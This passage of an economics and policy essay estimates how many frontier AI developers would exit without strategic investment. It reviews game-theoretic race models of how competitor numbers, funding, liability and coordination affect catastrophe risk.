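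Some of these companies' terms for supporting Anthropic are strict. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that help Anthropic pay for Broadcom's chips at 9% annual compound interest. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe almost $65 billion. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so it has not committed to providing that money if Anthropic's revenue falls short, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

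### The verdict on each developer

Three questions help separate developers that need a subsidy from those that merely receive strategic money. Did investors or lenders who wanted only a return take part on the same terms? Could revenue or other private money have replaced the strategic share? Has the developer's owner kept spending after investors objected?

The percentages in the table are rough judgements. They cover only exits that the loss of strategic money would cause, though a developer could also leave for other reasons.

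| Developer | Ordinary investors on the same terms? | Strategic money replaceable? | Owner spent despite objections? | Chance of exit by end of 2028 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 1% | High |
| Google | Only in Alphabet as a whole | Yes, from profits | No clear case | 2% | High |
| DeepSeek | Yes, or on worse terms than the state | Yes | No outside investors until 2026 | 5% | Medium |
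| Alibaba | Only in the parent | Probably | No clear case | 5% | Low |
| OpenAI | Some | Probably | No | 10% | Medium |
| Moonshot | Probably | Probably | No | 10% | Medium |
| Zhipu | Yes, since its listing | Yes | No | 10% | Medium |
| MiniMax | Yes, since its listing | Probably | No | 15% | Low |
| Amazon | Only in the parent | Yes, if the lab pays its way | No clear case | 15% | Low |
| xAI | Only in SpaceX as a whole | Uncertain | Too early to judge | 20% | Low |
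| Meta | Only in the parent | Uncertain | Yes, at Reality Labs | 25% | Low |

Adding the percentages gives an average of about 1.2 exits. If the exits were independent, there would be a 28% chance of none and a 2% chance of more than three. But they would tend to happen together, because one bad year for AI would hurt several developers.

OpenAI depends more on strategic investors than Anthropic does. Goldstein and Salib cite a Reuters report that Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank were investing in what became its $122 billion round. OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by March, so its business is large enough to attract ordinary investors, though they might insist on a lower valuation and slower spending. OpenAI could cut its spending substantially and still train competitive models, so it remains unlikely to leave the frontier.

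Labs inside large companies account for more than half of the expected exits. Nobody can buy shares in Meta's lab alone, so there is no market test of whether it is worth its cost. An owner who cared only about returns would compare running the lab with using someone else's model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public model in December, and Meta could probably run its advertising on such a model with little loss. Google would risk more by relying on an outside supplier because a better AI model could threaten its search business.

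xAI's position is similarly hard to judge. The $1.77 trillion valuation at SpaceX's listing in June 2026 also covered rockets and Starlink, and SpaceX might earn more by renting out all its chips than by training its own models. Amazon could do the same and sell more of other companies' models through Bedrock. Its Ergo model may still be good insurance against dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cost is small for a company of Amazon's size.

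The Chinese start-ups have found many private buyers for their shares, so losing state money would probably not drive many of them out. Chips may limit them more than money does, since a developer with another billion dollars may still struggle to buy the chips it wants. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. The estimates above would therefore be too low if the state also stopped helping developers get computing power.

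Strategic money probably matters most to developers just outside the eleven counted here. Without it, StepFun might have a one-in-three chance of giving up large-model training, and Mistral perhaps one in five. Including both would bring the total to thirteen developers and raise the expected number of exits from about 1.2 to about 1.7.

### Developers that have already left

Three American developers gave up frontier training in 2024. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. In March, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. In June, Amazon hired Adept's founders and many of its staff. In August, Google rehired the two founders of Character.AI and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion. All three start-ups continued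 with smaller ambitions.

These exits happened while investors were still eager to fund AI. Adept said its original plan would have required it to devote a lot of attention to raising money for its models. A good product and a famous founder were not enough to keep a developer at the frontier when the next model would cost several times as much as the last.

Inflection also shows why a rich strategic investor may stop funding a developer. Under the continuation rule, the strategic benefit counts only if the investor has to keep the company going to get it. Microsoft wanted people who could build AI models. Once it could hire them directly, it had little reason to pay for Inflection's next training run.

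Deals like these remove existing developers, but they can also attract new ones. Investors risk less by funding a lab if they expect a technology giant to pay for its staff should it fail, much as they would if they expected a government rescue. Inflection's investors, for example, reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in.

None of the three had a business close to the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's in 2026. Neither did Aleph Alpha, Baichuan or 01.AI, which also gave up frontier training. These cases suggest that exits are common among smaller developers, but give little idea of how a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would leave.

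### How strategic money can reduce the number of developers

Some developers might find it easier to survive if strategic investors spent less. Technology giants compete with independent labs for the same chips, electricity and researchers. When a giant buys hardware for a lab that will never earn back the cost, other buyers pay more. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing it had bought under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity under its long-term deals.

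OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $16 billion in 2025, mostly for computing. If other companies' spending raised the price of that computing by 20%, OpenAI would need about $3.2 billion more a year. A start-up with little spare cash might have to skip developing a model. But high prices also encourage suppliers to build more. New AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so part of the price increase may be temporary. Large orders from the technology giants may even have made chips cheaper in the long run by paying for new factories.

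It is harder to increase the supply of researchers than the supply of chips. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Competition for researchers also helped push DeepSeek to seek outside investors, which it had previously managed without.

Strategic investors can also widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. The $26 billion that seven technology companies paid for Anthropic shares in November was almost eight times Mistral's September round, although Anthropic needed the money far less. A chip supplier has good reason to invest in the customer that will buy the most chips, and a sovereign fund may want shares in the likely winner. The favoured developer can then reserve more computing capacity and keep its prices low for longer than its competitors.

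Nvidia wants to keep many customers and some governments want a domestic developer, and both work against this concentration. Still, if strategic money ended, some of the strongest competitors would lose cheap capital along with the weakest. Lower chip prices and salaries might then allow one or two developers listed in the table as likely to leave to stay.

### Would the market support several developers anyway?

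Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that several AI developers can compete without help from the government. They are replying mainly to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think AI may be a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying quantity Q, then in a natural monopoly

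C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

AI seems to fit this description because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. If two developers split the customers, both still have to pay for training. Narechania adds that a popular model attracts more users, whose data help the developer improve it and attract still more. On this view, a small early lead would grow until competitors gave up.

By Goldstein and Salib's figures, the market has room for several companies. They compare a possible training cost of $1 billion for GPT-5, and perhaps $5 billion for running OpenAI's models, with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. But OpenAI actually spent $34 billion that year. The cost of a single successful training run leaves out failed experiments, research staff and work on the next model, which a developer must also pay for to stay at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib attribute the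 labs' losses mostly to investment in research and growth, but those costs continue as long as competitors keep improving their models.

They also argue that a developer can follow the leader cheaply. The cost of training a model to a given standard has been halving about every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $350 million a year later. But waiting six months saves only about 40%, so falling costs alone do not make it cheap to stay half a year behind. A follower saves more by accepting a slightly weaker model, because the last small improvement takes a very large increase in computing. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at just over $5 million, excluding the research behind it. V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a twentieth of its reported cost.

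Goldstein and Salib's answer to the argument about user data is stronger. Developers now improve their models largely by having them practise on difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, so they need good problems more than millions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic also overtook Google, which had more money and data when they started. Both companies had money from technology giants, though, and it remains unclear whether ordinary investors would have provided it. Goldstein and Salib treat such funding as the normal way that capital from old businesses reaches new ones.

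Finally, AI models differ, so a customer may pay for more than one. A programmer may prefer Claude for coding and use ChatGPT for something else. These differences give each developer some freedom to charge more than its running costs, which it must do to pay for training.

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose that developers have equal shares of a market with yearly revenue R. A fraction m of the revenue is left after they pay to run their models, and each must spend F a year on research and training to stay competitive. The market can then support at most

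N = mR / F

developers. With revenue of $200 billion, a margin of 50% and research costs of $25 billion each, it can support four. If revenue doubles and research costs stay the same, there is room for eight. But if every developer doubles its research spending to keep up, there is still room for only four. The economist John Sutton found this pattern in food industries where companies competed through advertising. As the market grew, the leaders advertised more, and the number of large companies did not necessarily rise.

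Price competition reduces the number further. If cheap followers push the margin from 50% to 25%, the same $200 billion market supports only two developers at the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a capability index and cost 60% as much. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so customers remained willing to pay for the best models.

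Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in yearly revenue but keep only 1% of it as profit. They like this outcome because most of the benefit would go to society. But early investors would earn poor returns, and anyone who expected this would be reluctant to fund the next model. Strategic money could therefore matter more under fierce competition than under monopoly, because someone would have to accept a low return to keep all four companies training.

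The evidence for 2026 suggests that the market can support more than one leading developer. Anthropic and Google both have businesses that can pay for frontier training, and OpenAI has enough revenue to attract investors. There is much weaker evidence that the market would support another eight or ten developers on ordinary commercial terms. Most of them earn far less, and several release models that customers can run without paying them.

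### A range for the number of exits

If strategic money disappeared in a market like that of late 2026, probably between zero and three of the eleven developers would leave by the end of 2028, most likely one. Cheaper chips and staff would make a lower number more likely. With a two-month limit, the best guess is zero, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all probably stay.

In a slump, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic could probably keep training from profits or cash, but most of the other eight would need an owner or investor willing to accept a loss for some time. Without one, between three and six of them might leave. Most strategic money therefore makes little difference to the number of developers in a boom, but the same investors could determine how many survive a slump.

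These ranges assume that training costs do not grow much faster than revenue, and that developers can still buy computing from companies that have stopped investing in them. They also assume that ordinary investors were not counting on strategic investors or governments to step in later. If many were, they would leave too, and the boom-time estimate would be too low. The ranges do not cover developers that would never have reached the frontier without early strategic money. Anthropic and OpenAI might both be among those, though they now seem likely to survive without it.

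## Does an extra competitor make the race more dangerous?

Strategic money probably keeps about one extra developer at the frontier in a boom, and might keep three to six in a slump. An extra developer gives customers more choice and lower prices, but it may push its competitors to hurry, and it is one more place where a serious accident can happen. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from mathematical models.

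### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first such models. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

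A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, µ, measures how much capability matters relative to dropping precautions. When µ is small, a team can easily make up for low capability by dropping precautions. When µ is 5, the most capable team's lead can be five times what a competitor could gain by dropping all of them.

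Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also loses ε of safety in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the two are equal:

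se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding another team doesn't change the gain from cutting corners, but it gives each team less to lose, because each is less likely to win.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the second team would rather lose, which is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

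For example, take two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and let e be 1. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. A third team with a capability of 0.8 would cut the lead to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90%. A third team at 0.5 would change nothing. One at 1.5 would lead by 0.6 and lower the risk to 40%. On average, though, newcomers reduce the lead. The expected lead with n teams is µ/(n + 1), so a third team reduces it from µ/3 to µ/4.

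In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and a team with capability c chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to 1. The table shows the risk of disaster calculated from the formulas for all three cases when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 63% | 72% |
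| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only in the fifth row, where capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. There, only the weaker teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win. This exception probably doesn't describe frontier AI very well. Developers can test each other's models within days of release, so they know a good deal about their competitors' capability, though less about models still in development.

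Enmity can matter more than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits. Giving half to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits would in effect halve enmity. When three teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Removing the third team instead lowers it only to 67%.

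Strategic investors could raise or lower enmity between labs. MGX and Nvidia own shares in several competing labs, so when one lab beats another, they lose less than someone who owns only the losing lab. A government that wants its own country to lead may see a foreign victory as close to a disaster.

### Why a lab will not wait another month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at how fast labs go instead of how many precautions they take. The model covers a "takeoff period" from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all of them.

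A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H). In the main version of the model, another month's delay lowers H on balance. A lab accepts the delay only if it lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

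| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or the cost of receiving profits a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | How much the prize depends on timing: each month's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ) | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |

Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is the value each lab has whether or not it wins it. Gan sets Π at three times B. With κ at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5.

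The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier with the danger it adds. The lab gains r because its profits arrive sooner, and κ(N − 1)π/N because it is more likely to win the prize. It adds only one Nth of the danger that all the labs would add by speeding up together, so multiplying its gain by N gives the threshold for the full reduction in hazard. With three labs, the threshold is about 8.3%, of which 0.75% comes from discounting and 7.5% from the contest.

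If a common rule made every lab move at the same speed, no lab could win the prize by hurrying. The labs would also take all the danger into account, and the threshold would fall to r, or 0.25%.

| | Threshold per month | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
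| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities come from assumed inputs and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. The three-lab row therefore mostly repeats the assumptions. The other rows show how labs would respond if those assumptions were right. In the four-lab case, the labs already do as much research as the model allows, so adding a fifth would leave the risk at 81%.

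A lower starting risk makes the race matter less. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the three-lab threshold falls to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan notes that the median risk in surveys of AI researchers is 5% to 10%. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, three labs would not spend half their computing on research at any value of κ.

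### When each lab adds its own danger

The figures for two, three and four labs leave out the danger an extra lab would add even if no lab changed its speed. Gan assumes that labs working at a given speed create the same total danger however many there are, so at the same speed, each of four labs is less dangerous than each of three. This isolates the effect of competition on speed, but a real newcomer would also bring its own models, staff and security failures.

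Gan therefore tries a second version in which the danger from each lab stays the same as others join. With three labs as the starting point, the threshold becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

This gives about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Adding a fourth lab therefore makes each of the others do slightly less research.

In the first version, each newcomer reduced a lab's share of the total danger, which gave the lab less reason to be careful. That no longer happens when the danger each lab creates is fixed. A lab with many rivals also gains less by hurrying. A month's lead adds about 1.9 percentage points to a 50% chance of winning, but only 1.4 points to a 25% chance. The lab would still lose B in a catastrophe, so it has more reason to slow down.

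The total danger still rises, because four slightly slower labs together create more danger than three faster ones. If all four spent half their computing on research, the probability of catastrophe would be 84%, and the small slowdown lowers it only slightly. Gan finds that the total risk rises with each lab added from one to five, though this result depends on the numbers chosen.

Each newcomer in Gan's model also brings its own computing power. But in a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, labs share a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more labs shifts resources towards speed. Strategic money probably both adds computing power and increases competition for the existing supply, since it pays for new data centres and bids up the price of existing chips.

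### Does a laggard matter?

The labs in Gan's model are identical, but the developers that might leave the race without strategic money, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, are mostly some months behind the leaders. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team outside the top two doesn't affect the winner's precautions if everyone's capabilities are public. Under those conditions, keeping the eighth-best developer in the race would be harmless.

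Laggards matter more in Gan's contest. Suppose three labs are level and a fourth is six months behind. If κ is 0.075, the fourth lab still has a 17.5% chance of winning the prize, compared with 25% if it were level. If κ is 0.5, its chance is less than 2%, and the leaders could ignore it. Gan did not estimate κ from sales or market shares, so we can't tell from the model which value is more realistic. But OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which suggests that developers can catch up.

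Even a trailing lab that doesn't affect the leaders' speed can release a dangerous model or let criminals steal one. But it can also learn from accidents at the leading labs before its own models are as capable as theirs.

### An experiment on falling behind

Laggards might also be more willing to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other company.

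In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more that round. Each player earned 1 if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the opponent earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of experimental money, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

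The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play more safely than those facing 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just chosen unsafe. This result held in several versions of the main analysis but narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis registered in advance.

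The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, those who were ahead took slightly more risks. The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence.

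The rules also gave laggards an unusual reason to play unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payment at no risk. An AI developer in last place has no such protection, and if it causes a disaster, its competitors and the public may suffer too. The experiment also kept the number of competitors fixed. The tendency to follow an opponent is more relevant to the effect of an extra developer, because if developers behave the same way, one reckless newcomer could make more careful competitors take risks too.

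### Deploying too early or too late

Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. Releasing a product reveals for certain whether it is unsafe, while testing may miss the problem. The company that releases first keeps more than half the market if its product is safe.

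In this example, tests always reveal whether a product is safe. A safe product earns $10 billion in each of two periods for whoever controls the market, and an unsafe one costs its maker $50 billion in damages before the company withdraws it. Each of the two companies' products has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and both are safe 72% of the time. A company that releases its product untested loses $2 billion on average in the first period. The companies would earn the most in total if both tested first.

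Suppose a company that is alone in releasing early keeps 80% of the market in the second period. Its extra 30 percentage points are worth $3 billion if both products are safe, or $2.16 billion on average. That is more than the $2 billion loss, so each company releases early whatever the other does.

If the first company keeps only 70%, its advantage is worth $1.44 billion, and it would not release early alone. If both release early, they share the market and the loss, and each loses only $1 billion. Each will therefore release early if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to fear of missing out. At 60%, the advantage is worth $0.72 billion and both wait.

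Two companies may instead wait too long to release their products when testing is unreliable and the products have similar flaws. If one company releases first, the other can see whether that product is safe and so learn about its own. Each would therefore like the other to take the risk of going first, and both may wait even when they would earn more in total if both released early.

Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but by entry they mean early release, so their result does not imply that AI has too few developers. They also judge whether entry is sufficient by the companies' joint profits. When an accident would do great harm to society, waiting is usually better for the public, even if each company waits only because it hopes the other will go first.

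The model always has two companies, so it does not show what a third would do. A third company might be more patient because it could learn from two competitors' releases, but it could also lose customers to both while it waited. A company that can withstand losing customers for a while has less reason to hurry, so a newcomer with a rich parent company might wait when a start-up would not.

### Sharing discoveries and shrinking the prize

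Gan finds that labs would slow down if they all published every discovery about capabilities immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no race to win. Each lab's research would also speed up all the others, so each lab would take account of the whole danger its research added. The labs would choose the same speed as under a common rule, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

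Real publication falls well short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a lead in the meantime, and a lab that keeps some of its research private still has a reason to race. Discoveries also reach foreign competitors, which Gan's model omits. The leading American labs do not publish their best models. A developer that is already behind tells them little by publishing its own, so they still have a reason to race each other.

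It might still weaken that reason by making leadership less profitable. Gan assumes the prize stays the same size when more labs join, but a newcomer that sells good models cheaply would probably shrink it. In Gan's formula, a fourth lab that cut the prize by about 37% without changing B would keep the threshold at the three-lab figure of 8.3%. A cut of two-thirds would lower the threshold to 5.5%, not much above the figure for two labs. An extra competitor could then slow the race overall, unless the danger from its own models outweighed this effect.

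This is a serious objection to the simple claim that more competitors mean more risk, but whether it applies depends on what the leading labs are competing for. A cheap model six months behind the leaders can take many of their ordinary customers. It reduces the prize less if the leaders expect the first lab with much more capable AI to gain lasting power, or to use that AI to pull further ahead.

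### When competitors can pace themselves

In Gan's model, the number of labs affects the risk of catastrophe much less than whether a common rule binds them. Going from three labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while a common rule lowers it to 6%. One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk about as much as one leaving. If it cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

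Companies may sometimes slow down together without being forced to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, lower than the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster could end both companies' profits, but only if the leading company moves beyond what safety researchers can handle.

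The outcome depends on three more numbers: the rate α at which a company's own progress raises its profits, the rate β at which its rival's progress lowers them, and the effective hazard, which measures how dangerous it is to keep racing.

| Effective hazard | Can racing last? | Can pacing last? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two limits | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

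If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between these limits, both companies would earn more by moving at the speed of safety research, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Above the upper limit, the danger is so great that a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

When the companies pace themselves, the one behind keeps going at full speed until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. The laggard's speed does no harm in this model because only the most advanced technology creates danger. But if safety research is already far behind, the leader will not wait, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still exposed to the danger.

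Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company sees its rival's models only on release, the rival can build up a lead before the company can respond. At some levels of danger, pacing works only if this delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that teams usually take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to each other. Frontier developers release models every few months and can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic on this point.

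A third company does not necessarily prevent restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses companies that can stop development but not restart it. If everyone sees immediately when a company stops, there is a limit to how far two companies will go, and the paper notes that the same argument works for any number. Past that limit, the last company still developing would want to stop. When two companies remain, one can therefore stop without being overtaken by the other, and the same reasoning applies when three remain.

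The argument depends on both visibility and trust. Two companies may keep going until there is a disaster if news that one has stopped travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. The paper does not extend these two results to more than two companies, but trust is likely to be harder in a larger group. If a company thought each of five competitors had an independent 90% chance of being willing to stop, it would put the chance that all five were willing at only 59%.

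The companies in both papers hold back because a disaster would end their own profits. Competitors may find it harder to trust a developer whose backer cares more about beating another country, or whose founder would keep going at a loss. Strategic money could therefore make pacing more difficult even if it added only one developer that was behind the others.

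## Does easier money make an AI developer more careful?

Strategic money may change how a developer behaves even if it doesn't change the number of competitors. A lab with several years of cash can delay a release or run more tests without worrying about its next funding round. But a lab that can count on its backer has less reason to listen to customers, lenders and other shareholders, some of whom may care about safety. Which effect is stronger depends on what the developer would lose by being careless and on how its competitors react.

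### Having something to lose

A developer close to bankruptcy has little reason to fear a lawsuit. Suppose a safety test costs $500 million and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $50 billion of damage by two percentage points. The test prevents $1 billion of damage on average, so it is worth running. But a developer with only $10 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so the test saves it $200 million on average, and it would rather skip the test. A developer with $50 billion would run the test because it would save the full $1 billion on average.

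More money makes the developer more careful in this example because its own money is at risk. Expecting a government rescue can undo this effect. If the richer developer thought the government would pay more than half the damages, the test would save it less than $500 million and it would skip the test too. A large cash reserve and a government guarantee both help a lab survive losses, but they have opposite effects on its caution. A rich parent company may not make a lab much more careful if the lab is a separate company whose debts the parent does not have to pay.

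*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe releases even when the worst outcome is human extinction, after which nobody could sue. The smaller accidents that lead to lawsuits come from the same failures as the largest ones, so a developer that tries to avoid the smaller accidents also makes the largest less likely. Real managers may respond less predictably to penalties. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players who faced a maximum setback risk of 90% did not play significantly safer after the first round than players who faced only 10%.

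### Resources and the number of rivals

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses once the number of companies passes a critical point. Companies expect to gain from AGI on average when there are fewer of them than this, and when there are more, they expect to lose but race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, says that extra resources may improve safety when there are few companies.

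A small model with the same ingredients, though not the paper's own equations, shows how the sign can change. Each developer puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of arriving first is proportional to s, and if it does, its AI causes a disaster with probability s. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every developer D. Each developer chooses its own s to maximise

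[s(1 − s) − D × (sum of all developers' s²)] / (k + sum of all developers' s).

The top line weighs the chance of a safe victory against the chance of a disaster at any lab. The bottom line allows for the wait through k, which is the rate at which developers discount the future divided by the resources each one has, so more money lowers k. The table shows the risk of disaster when D is 0.5 and everyone's resources rise tenfold, which lowers k from 1 to 0.1.

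| Developers | Risk before | Risk with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 27% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 36% | 37% |

With fewer than four developers, AGI is worth having on average, so each developer neglects safety to get it sooner. Extra resources bring AGI sooner anyway, so each developer can put a larger share of its resources into safety. With more than four, AGI leaves the average developer worse off, so each has a reason to delay it. But when rivals have ten times the resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever one developer does. Slowing down then delays it very little, so each developer shifts towards speed.

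The critical number in this small model is 2 + 1/D. If a disaster were as bad for each developer as a safe victory would be good (D = 1), the critical number would fall from four to three. Extra money leads a developer without rivals to cut its risk by 11 percentage points, but leads each of two rivals to cut it by only 4.

Companies may race towards something that makes them worse off on average. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result by a different method and calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region".

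Nobody has measured whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number. Eleven developers are within about six months of the frontier, but most of them have a smaller chance of winning than the leaders, so each of those should count as less than one developer. Investors in Anthropic's share sale evidently expected to gain from more capable AI. That is weak evidence about the risk of disaster, since a share price may leave out most of the harm a disaster would do.

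Competition, rather than a lack of money, seems to stop the best-funded labs from slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Google's profits could fund Hassabis's lab through a long pause, so he was presumably worried about competitors rather than running out of money.

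### A cautious public lab

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that puts safety before speed can make everyone better off under some conditions. The project might itself win the race. UChicago Harris adds that it could encourage private companies to be more careful, and notes that Switzerland is pursuing a similar idea.

The small model's results are more mixed. With two private developers that have plenty of resources, the risk of disaster is 27%. Adding a third private developer would raise it to 31%. Adding instead a public lab that had the same resources but put only 10% of them into speed would lower the risk from 27% to 25%, because the public lab would sometimes win. The risk would fall even though the private developers would take slightly more risk in response to another rival.

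A government or other investor might reduce risk more by getting a leading lab to commit to being more careful than by paying for a new lab. If one of the two private developers committed to putting only 10% of its resources into speed, the other would cut its share from 27% to 22%, and the overall risk would fall to 18%. UChicago Harris describes the same response in the full model, where a believable promise by one company to go slower leads its competitors to slow down.

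Either approach works only if the cautious lab stays cautious when it is losing. A government that set up a public lab mainly to get ahead of another country would be tempted to drop its precautions as soon as the lab fell behind.

### Cheap computing

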